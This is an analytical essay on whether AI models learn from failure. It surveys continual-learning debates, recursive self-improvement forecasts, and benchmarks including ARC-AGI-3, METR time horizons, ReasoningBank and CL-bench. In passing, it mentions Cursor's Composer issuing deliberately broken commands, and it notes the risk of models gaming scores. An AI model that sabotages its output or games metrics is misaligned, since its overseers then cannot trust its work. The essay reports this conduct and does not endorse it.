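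Long contexts also take a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context. From training, it retains only about 0.075 bits per token of text, about 35 million times less. A context of a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Newer designs use less memory, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. But he suspects that keeping everything is the wrong goal, because people learn by compressing experience into a few general lessons, and the compression itself helps them apply those lessons elsewhere.

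Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent person associated with the optimistic view. In August 2025 he said that Anthropic had "some evidence" on continual learning, a remark that Transformer contrasts with the views of Patel and Sutskever. When asked on Patel's podcast why models tend to get worse as their context grows, he suggested that developers may train a model on short contexts and then offer it to users with long ones.

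This sounds like an engineering fault, and the obvious fix is to train on longer contexts. Patel sees a broader problem, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He asks why practice on office tasks would carry over to building a company if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. Both readings could be right. Training on longer contexts may well fix the fault, but each attempt at a longer task is slower and more expensive.

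Patel also gives an example of training that carries over poorly. Models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He thinks this is because a lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming problem, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without Amazon blocking them. He expects labs to solve this problem by building copies of popular websites. But nobody can build a thousand copies of an election campaign or a court case. If skill in those areas comes only from real attempts, a model has to learn a great deal from very few of them.

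### The laboratory as the learner

In a third group of replies, researchers accept that a released model doesn't learn from its failures but question whether that matters if its developer learns from them. The developer can collect the failures, work out what went wrong and train the next version on the result. Cursor already does a fast version of this.

Some evidence suggests that developers can make substantial progress without much outside help. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that Patel funded and Princeton student Jerry Han carried out. It compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. Most of the gain in data came from improved filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can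 produce without expertise in other fields. This counts against Javed's claim that synthetic data depends on experts in each field. But the study covers only pre-training, and Javed's drone would need knowledge that may not be in any text.

Developers are also handing more of this work to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. As that share grows, Javed's question about the engineers' vacation matters somewhat less.

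In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together Beren Millidge of Zyphra, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the debate, all three expect the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point they think continual learning will have been solved. They see continual learning as developers producing new models much faster than they do now, and think it needn't involve a new kind of learner.

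Tworek's argument suggests the reply that in this arrangement the laboratory is the learner and the model is its product. Similarly, a hospital can learn from a surgeon's mistake and change its procedures to make the next patient safer, even if the surgeon has retired and learned nothing. Javed comes close to the same point in the Sequoia Capital interview. He counts Cursor's updates as continual learning, but complains that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other people who want to teach it something else.

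When a supplier updates its model frequently, it often makes no practical difference to the user whether the model or the supplier did the learning. Suppose a company runs into the same software fault once a week. If its supplier releases a new model every 13 weeks, the company may encounter the fault a dozen times before it gets a model that can handle it. If the supplier updates the model daily, the company encounters the fault only once.

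It does make a difference when someone is stuck this afternoon, because even a five-hour cycle is too slow, or when the lesson is too local to share. Knowledge of how one company's departments work together, or which of its reports nobody trusts, would be useless to other customers, and the company may not want it in a shared model. The supplier could train a separate copy for each customer, but a single customer produces little data, and O'Neill says copies updated this way start to lose their general abilities after hundreds of small updates.

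The distinction also matters when nobody at the laboratory recognises the failure. Cursor's staff caught Composer's deliberately broken commands because they were watching for problems like that, but bad business advice may look fine to everyone for years.

If AI systems come to find the failures, diagnose them and run the training themselves, the reply becomes harder to defend. The model that failed would still be frozen, but it would be part of a system that learns from failure without people. Whether that system meets Tworek's standard depends on whether "the model" in his argument means one set of weights or everything the developer runs.

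### How Patel changed his mind

Patel kept to his diagnosis long after June 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it odd that some people expected AGI soon and also approved of the labs' spending on RL. Labs were paying an industry of suppliers to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. If a system that learned like a person were close, it could pick up those skills on the job, and the money would be wasted.

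By June 2026 he had become more hopeful that somebody would solve the problem. In a post that month, he wrote that labs use between 30% and 50% of their computing power to run models for users but waste almost all of that experience. It shows exactly what mistakes the models make in real work, yet almost none of it is used to improve them. He compared the models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. By the end of 2027, he suggested, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train what the AI had learned back into its weights.

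He doesn't say what happens after a thumbs down. As he describes it, the model would learn from weeks that went well, including any failures it overcame along the way, but not from a week that simply failed, which is the case Tworek cares about most.

In August, Dwarkesh Patel was still sure that written notes couldn't replace learning through practice. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries, and so on. Patel thinks AI that has to work this way can't do whole jobs as well as people can.

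Patel (2026) published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, possibly only months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

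Patel bases his view on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI has done best where results are easy to check, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But Patel argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He considers the lack of it a real limitation in mathematics, where a proof is partly a means to understanding. AI labs mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, so he thinks trying a huge number of ideas and keeping the ones that work is far more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

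He also cites signs that the speed-up has already begun. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much they get done. METR's finding is better evidence, but it covers only well-scoped tasks, where everyone agrees AI is strong.

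Patel makes this opening argument without mentioning continual learning, but he returned to the subject eleven days later when he answered readers' objections. He still holds, as he has for a year and a half, that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He also says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but he considers it a narrow intelligence, like GPT-3 before it.

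Patel still accepts that models lack an important way of learning, but he no longer assumes that it will take a long time to find. If frozen models can do AI research, they can search for it even if they don't have it themselves. He expects them to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that are capable in the general way people are. Tworek is counting on something similar, since Core Automation's first project is to automate its own research.

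The weak point is the assumption that AI research can do without the abilities that models lack. O'Neill worries that the next big advance will need a new kind of technology that today's AI may be unable to invent, which would stall progress. He distinguishes research towards a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can state beforehand, such as the decision to train a model to predict text. Schulman finds that each new model impresses people at first but seems dull after a while, partly because its judgement is still limited. A reader, Cindy Wu, made the related objection to Patel that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that measures the right thing and that models can't game. Wu thinks defining such a score is most of the work of making AGI.

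Patel answered with examples of such scores, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which people do much faster than AI. This score measures learning itself. If it is a good measure, automated researchers could work on learning from failure as they would on any other target, and Tworek's own belief that models can improve almost without limit at whatever developers train them on suggests they would succeed. But a new game gives clear feedback within minutes, so a system could become excellent at learning games and still learn little from a failed product launch.

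Lambert and Patel have nearly swapped views. In 2025 Lambert was confident that scaling up existing systems would deliver everything that mattered about continual learning, while Patel thought continual learning was a serious bottleneck. By late 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Lambert also saw engineering speeding up enormously, but doubted that this would lead to superintelligence.

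### Four questions that divide them

Researchers disagree on four questions. Experiments can largely answer the first three, but the answer to the fourth also depends on what people mean by AGI.

1. **Do models stay stuck after they fail?** Tworek says they do, and Sutton says that nothing unexpected really changes them. Patel credits RL with producing agents that try another strategy when they hit a roadblock. The useful test is whether a model's later attempts are better than its first, and by how much.

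2. **Can notes and long context replace learning?** Lambert thinks they can for most purposes, if the system finds the right context at the right time. Patel thinks that they can't pass on a skill, and Javed wants both context and changing weights. The answer may differ between jobs that people learn from documents and jobs that they learn by practice.

3. **Can failures change a model's weights without doing damage?** Tworek thinks today's training is too fragile to leave running. Sutton thinks the right algorithm will cure forgetting, and O'Neill reports that current methods still cause it after hundreds of small updates.

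4. **Does AGI require learning after release?** Lambert already called the models of 2025 a form of AGI, while Tworek withholds the name until a model can get itself unstuck. Sutskever puts learning at the centre of what developers should be building. Those who expect the developer to do the learning also have to say whether AGI is a property of a single model or of the model together with the laboratory that keeps replacing it.

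## Do models stay stuck after they fail?

Within a single task, a model with frozen weights can benefit from a failure only through its context. If Tworek is right, its later attempts should be little better than its first. Otherwise, it should be able to go wrong, perhaps many times, and still finish the task.

### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The model gets all 100 steps right about 37% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and it completes the task about 90% of the time.

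With an error rate *e*, a repaired share *r* and *n* steps, the chance of success is

$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

Repairs matter more as tasks get longer. The error rate is 1% per step throughout this table:

| Steps | No repairs | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |

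A model that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none of them would get the same final score as the model in the last column, so you can't tell from the score alone whether a model made few errors or repaired most of them.

To repair an error, a model has to detect it and then fix it. If a model detects 95% of its errors and fixes 95% of those, it repairs about 90% overall. If it detects only half, it can't repair more than half, however good it is at fixing them. When a test fails or an error message appears, the model doesn't have to detect the error on its own. So what, if anything, alerts the model to its errors matters a great deal in any study of whether models recover.

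### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes a constant error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the rate rises for many models, partly because of their own mistakes.

In the experiment, each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

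Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier error therefore couldn't by itself lower the score on a later turn, but accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it might have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers in the context. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models that answer without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers planted more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Making the models bigger solved the problem with length but not the problem with errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning.

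Pre-training is a likely explanation. It teaches models to predict how a text continues, and a page of wrong sums is fairly likely to continue with another wrong sum. In-context learning depends on the same ability to pick up a pattern. A model can treat a failure in its context as evidence of what doesn't work or as an example to imitate, and these models seem to have treated it partly as an example.

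That is quite close to what Tworek describes, but it didn't happen to the kind of model he helped to invent. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. RL may push a model to aim for success instead of a plausible continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models never referred back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

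Models avoided this kind of sticking largely by ignoring past failures. This keeps a failure from making the next attempt worse, but it doesn't help the model improve. That is enough for keeping a running total, but an assistant that ignored its first failed fix for the esbuild bug would probably rewrite the retry loop again.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even the largest models in the study couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. When models could reason, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. That low rate must come partly from careful arithmetic, and may also come partly from catching errors before answering.

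Newer models have since replaced all of these. Sinha and colleagues also saw self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including simulated online shopping. They warn that their results describe the models of the time and aren't inherent to the transformer architecture. The study is now most useful for explaining one way that models got stuck and what got them out.

### Tests where nothing signals a mistake

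The "reasoning collapse" that The Decoder linked to Tworek's remarks comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks has $2^N-1$ moves. Reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

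The models usually made their first wrong move early, at around move 40 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with ten. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), summarising the study, notes that they also used far fewer tokens once a puzzle was too hard for them, as if they recognised that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. If so, this is the closest these experiments come to showing a model become hopeless.

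Ordinary uncorrected errors would look much like a "collapse". If half of all first errors have happened by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the puzzle 58% of the time with five disks, 11% with seven and 1% with eight. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results similarly. They think the models evidently know the correct plan, because they follow it for many moves before making a mistake in carrying it out.

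Other researchers objected to the design. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several leading models of the time received a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks and wrote a short program to print the moves, instead of listing all 32,767. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. This is a fair point about the output format, but it proves less about reasoning than it may seem to, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Apple's researchers answered the objection that the models had run out of room by pointing out that the failures came well within the models' context limits.

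A more serious problem for Tworek's premise is that the models wrote out the whole list of moves in one pass, without being told that move 40 broke the rules. A child playing with wooden disks would see the mistake straight away. The experiment shows that reasoning models in 2025 often failed to notice their own mistakes in a long list, but not what they would have done if someone had pointed the mistakes out.

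*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, tests models in a setting closer to everyday use. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, and a second language model played the user and revealed the pieces over the course of a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts a list, then mention that the order should be descending, and finally add that it should skip blank entries. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the simulated user had nothing left to reveal.

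As the title says, the models got lost. A model could give several wrong answers and still pass, but the simulated user supplied the instruction piece by piece, and nobody told the model to expect this or suggested how to handle it. A model that guessed too early had to work out for itself that new information had made its answer wrong. People who use chatbots will recognise this weakness, but it is a weakness in noticing mistakes.

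Patel did give models plenty of feedback on his podcast work, but it was about things like whether a clip was interesting, and even a good editor can't always say what is wrong with a clip.

### Long tasks with answers to check

Models could recover from a mistake even before Tworek made his argument, when someone explained it to them. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, described asking GPT-5 for help with a proof (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its answer was wrong. Aaronson explained how he knew, and after more reasoning it apologised and gave a better answer. This happened a few times, and he compared the process to working with a graduate student or a colleague.

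This is one expert's experience with one problem, but it counts against the harsher reading of Tworek's complaint, that models stay stuck even while someone corrects them. Aaronson concluded that the model could help "you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing", so at that point he still had to notice the mistakes himself, though the model did much of the work of fixing them.

Since then, models have become able to do much longer tasks without an expert's help. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to make that prediction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are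 improving rapidly* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If an hour of skilled work contains ten steps that could go wrong, a model with a one-hour horizon makes a lasting error on about 6.7% of steps, and one with a 27-hour horizon on about 0.26%. Ten is an invented number, but whatever the number, lasting errors must have become about 27 times rarer if the old and new tasks are comparable.

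METR's measure doesn't distinguish between models making fewer mistakes and models fixing more of them, and they have probably improved at both. But it is hard to imagine a 27-hour software job in which everything works the first time. Programs crash, tests fail, and instructions are out of date. The 27 hours includes the time skilled people spend dealing with these problems. A model that gave up at the first unexplained error would rarely finish tasks this long, let alone finish half of them.

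METR also tested models on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may not last.

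### Unfamiliar games

Models have seen so much code in training that they may often already know the solution to a coding task, which leaves them little failure to recover from. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small abstract games, avoids this problem. According to Chollet (2026), who introduced the benchmark, the games come without instructions and don't use language or outside knowledge. A player has to try actions, see what happens, and work out both the rules and the goal. Almost any first theory will be partly wrong, so a player that couldn't learn from failed attempts would make no progress.

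In March 2026, people could solve all of these games, but the best AI systems scored below 1%. This closely fit the argument Tworek had made two months earlier.

It no longer does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished it. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

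The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, which if anything makes people look more efficient than they are. But ARC Prize has relaxed it since the launch. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard was the second-best human player on each level, which rewarded luck, and that the new one reflects more typical play. This makes high scores easier to get, but probably explains only a small part of a rise from under 1% to almost 100%.

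Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs. A system that tried every possible move might eventually finish a level without understanding anything. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person, but found that the best models are about as efficient as people, or better, once they work out how a game behaves. Patel's remark that people master an unseen video game much faster than AI may be true of commercial games, which are far bigger, but it is now false for these small ones.

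Astra's score depends heavily on how much of its earlier work it can access. ARC Prize ran the same weights on the same games with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a task. One lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Earlier reasoning kept too |
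|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes alone, Astra generally needed to reason a lot to do well, and even then it lost more than a third of the points. When it could also use its earlier reasoning, it did almost perfectly at every setting. Most of its failures with notes alone therefore seem to have come from losing track of what it had already found out.

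Sinha and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their models did better when the researchers removed the record of earlier mistakes, while Astra does much better when it keeps the record of its earlier work. The tasks differ, since a wrong sum contains no useful information about the next one, whereas an action that unexpectedly does nothing helps reveal a game's rules. But Astra also seems to use its history as evidence in a way those older models didn't.

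ARC Prize gives some idea of how. Astra wrote compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote small programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one with rules for combat and another for guards that move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A model that writes down what it expects, checks, and changes its rules when the two don't match is doing at least much of what surprise does for a person, despite what Sutton says about language models.

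Developers can also build this habit into the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which builds a working model of each game and tries to prove it false before planning with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July. Another system, Retrodict, requires the model to show that any rule it proposes would have predicted everything seen so far before it can take another action. In both systems, part of the ability to recover comes from the harness, which would matter to Tworek if he wants the model to get itself unstuck.

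### The third day of a proof

Games with a few levels are still much easier than the problems on which experts get stuck for years. One such problem was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. If true, it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Researchers proved many special cases, but a proposed proof of the full conjecture, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to contain a mistake.

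*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's system found a complete proof during the third day of a run. The system used several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the theorem twice.

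The system took three days, even though it can write a page in seconds, so it very likely went down some wrong paths. PSI's account is mainly about the theorem and includes little that would help explain how the system got off those paths. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what role the company's harness played compared with the model. The system may have learned something from each dead end about where to look next, or PSI may have run many instances, most of which failed, and one got lucky. Both would end with the same proof, but only the first would be learning from failure in the sense that matters here.

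Anthropic has published more about an earlier run, in which Claude failed for quite some time. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. Claude came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked.

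Sumner told Claude to try again. This time it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself (subagents). Two developed the main ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 tried to come up with something new and failed, and 13 checked the arguments. The subagents also ran thousands of numerical checks against known values and refereed one another's work. They proved that the hypothesis holds for at least 67.2% of the zeros it concerns, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but they didn't prove it in full.

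Sumner contributed almost no information. His messages were mostly variations on "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make any progress. Anthropic adds that Claude may have learned from its training data that such problems are hard and that AI is limited.

Both sides can use this story. After 650 failures the model stopped and a person had to restart it, so it failed Tworek's standard of a system that gets itself unstuck. But the notes on his podcast episode list encouragement among the things users try without success, and here it worked. The model could already go further without any change to its weights, and lacked only persistence. A developer could supply that with a few lines of code that send "keep going" whenever the model stops. Someone would still have to decide when to give up, because the same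 code would keep a model working forever on a problem it could not solve.

Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether the second session used the 650 failed ideas, but it does say that Claude went much deeper the second time, so luck wasn't the only difference between the attempts. Claude also proved something it hadn't set out to prove, which Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, called significant progress on a related problem. Mathematicians often get unstuck in the same way, by finding a nearby question they can answer. Still, a company is far more likely to write about a run like this one than about a run in which another 60 subagents also found nothing, so this run doesn't show how often a second push succeeds.

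A third project shows how much automatic checking can help. Anthropic also had Claude translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean can verify, which people had expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems and ultimately using 29,500 of them.

The agents could not have done this without a checker. If each of those 29,500 theorems had had a one in 1,000 chance of containing an undetected error, the finished proof would have contained about 30 errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would have been less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof before other proofs can depend on it. The agents still had to find a correct proof of each theorem, but they didn't have to judge for themselves whether it was correct.

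### How much clear feedback explains

In all of these successes, the model got quick, clear feedback from outside when it was wrong. A test failed, Lean rejected a proof, or a game piece didn't move. Where models did badly, they usually had no such feedback. For example, nobody could run a program to check whether a philosophical argument deserved a seven. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most discoveries with AI so far have come in fields where checking a result is relatively fast.

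Models need more than clear feedback to recover from failure, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The games gave the same feedback in March, when the best models scored below 1%, as they did when Astra played them. The feedback showed that the March models were failing, but they still couldn't do anything about it, so something about the models had to change as well.

The most likely explanation is training. In an analysis of how fast AI capabilities have grown, Epoch AI points out that tasks with clear answers are also the easiest for developers to use in RL. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Clear feedback may therefore help both during a task, when the model can see that an attempt has failed, and earlier, in training, when developers can reward the model for getting past thousands of similar failures.

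The distinction matters for Tworek's argument. If models recover mainly because of feedback during the task, they should recover in any field as long as someone tells them clearly what went wrong. Aaronson's exchange with GPT-5 fits this explanation, since he did the checking himself. If they recover mainly because of training, they will do so well only in fields where their developers could give them a lot of practice. Patel's example of ordinary websites fits this second explanation better, since the feedback there is clear but practice is hard to get.

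ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best evidence that the skill carries over. Astra got its 99.9% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so it can't have practised on those exact games, though OpenAI may well have trained it on similar ones. Failure is also easier to learn from in these games than in most of life. ARC Prize acknowledges that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and that an action in the same situation always has the same result. A failed prediction therefore means the player's theory is wrong, whereas a product can fail even if the plan behind it was good.

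Tworek's premise now looks too strong as a general claim about what happens within a single task. Current models routinely get past errors that show up within seconds or minutes and have a definite cause, including in games they have never seen, and they sometimes get past dead ends in research mathematics. They are worse at recovering from failures that look like success, such as an answer that made sense before the user mentioned one more requirement. Stopping too soon is another weakness, at least in the run with 650 ideas, and is probably the easiest to fix. These studies barely cover failures that take months to appear. Most of those would appear after the task had ended, so a model would need some way to retain the lesson.

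METR's poor results on judgement likewise show only that the models' submissions were bad, not that the models stay stuck. A new employee's first design for an experiment might be useless too. METR's researchers could test Tworek's claim by explaining to a model what was wrong with its design, asking for another, and repeating this to see whether the tenth was any better than the first.

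## Can notes and long context replace learning?

A system built on a frozen model can use external memory to carry a lesson into a new task. For the esbuild bug, one saved sentence would be enough. Lambert expects systems of this kind to supply most of what people want from continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, widens the definition to include new abilities stored in the harness as well as in the weights. The label matters less than whether such a system gets better at later tasks, which researchers have now measured in several ways.

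### How a lesson reaches the next task

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an external memory that keeps lessons from failures as well as successes. Agents do web-browsing or coding tasks one at a time, with no answer key, and add to the memory after each task. Suppose an agent with this kind of memory runs into the esbuild bug.

The model first attempts the task by rewriting the retry loop, but it gets the same false error message. If it never looks at the translated code, the record shows that one idea was wrong but not what caused the error.

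A language model then reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded. This judge was right 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, so a plausible but useless fix could easily enter the memory as a success.

Next, the model writes one or more lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and advice. It records what worked after a success and what to avoid after a failure. It may draw the wrong lesson, for example that retry loops need more careful error handling. It may also write a lesson too vague to help, such as "check your assumptions".

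The system adds the lesson to those already stored. ReasoningBank never removes any, although *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, treats revision and forgetting as a separate stage. Once the engineers upgrade to a version of esbuild that fixes the fault, an old note about it could send the agent looking for a bug that no longer exists.

When given a new task, the system retrieves lessons from the past tasks most similar to it. But two problems with the same cause can look quite different. If the esbuild fault caused a missing-file error in another program, a search based on that error might not find a note about retries.

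Finally, the agent has to apply the lesson. It can overlook a good one or follow one that doesn't fit.

### What failures add

Despite these weak points, the loop raises success rates. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time with no memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank, which also reduced the number of steps it needed. It reached 42.1% with Synapse, an earlier system that stores records of past attempts, and 44.1% with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), another earlier system that stores routines from successful attempts. On real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised the same model's success rate from 34.2% to 38.8%.

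Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether lessons from failures helped. On the 187 shopping tasks, the model's success rate was 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes therefore added about 14 completed tasks, and lessons from failures added about six more. Six tasks with one model is weak evidence, but it bears directly on Tworek's complaint. The form of the memory also mattered, since adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

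The results barely changed when the researchers varied the judge's accuracy between 70% and 90%, though perfect labels worked best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), instead keep the lessons in one long "playbook" of short entries, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 56.1% when it built one as it worked, without seeing correct answers. Starting with a playbook already built on training tasks raised this to 59.5%. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, reached 51.9%. The main ablations, which test ACE with one component removed at a time, don't remove its lessons from failures, so they don't show how much those lessons contributed.

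In AppWorld, the agent gets a clear sign of failure when its code crashes. On a task that involved labelling terms in financial documents, ACE's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had no correct answers to learn from, and rose to 76.7% when it did. On another financial task, which involved calculations, accuracy improved by 11 points even without correct answers. Clear feedback helps models recover within a task, and it seems to matter at least as much when they carry lessons into later tasks, since a lesson based on a wrong judgement can spoil those tasks too.

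### Learning from an unfamiliar text

A correct lesson is useless if the model can't learn from what it reads. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in isolation. Experts wrote 500 texts containing material that models were unlikely to know, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks. The average for ten models was 17.2%, and without the texts the score was below 1%.

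The texts average about 10,400 tokens and none exceeds 65,000, so they fit easily into a modern context window. The models also had most of the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its text, where they were usually stated explicitly. It also tested twelve ways to help models use the texts and found only limited gains over putting the whole text in the context.

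The scoring makes the models look worse at learning than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 17. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned most of what it read and still missed a detail in most answers. These scores date from February 2026, and today's models would probably do better.

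### Getting better from one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests whether experience with earlier tasks helps with later ones. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

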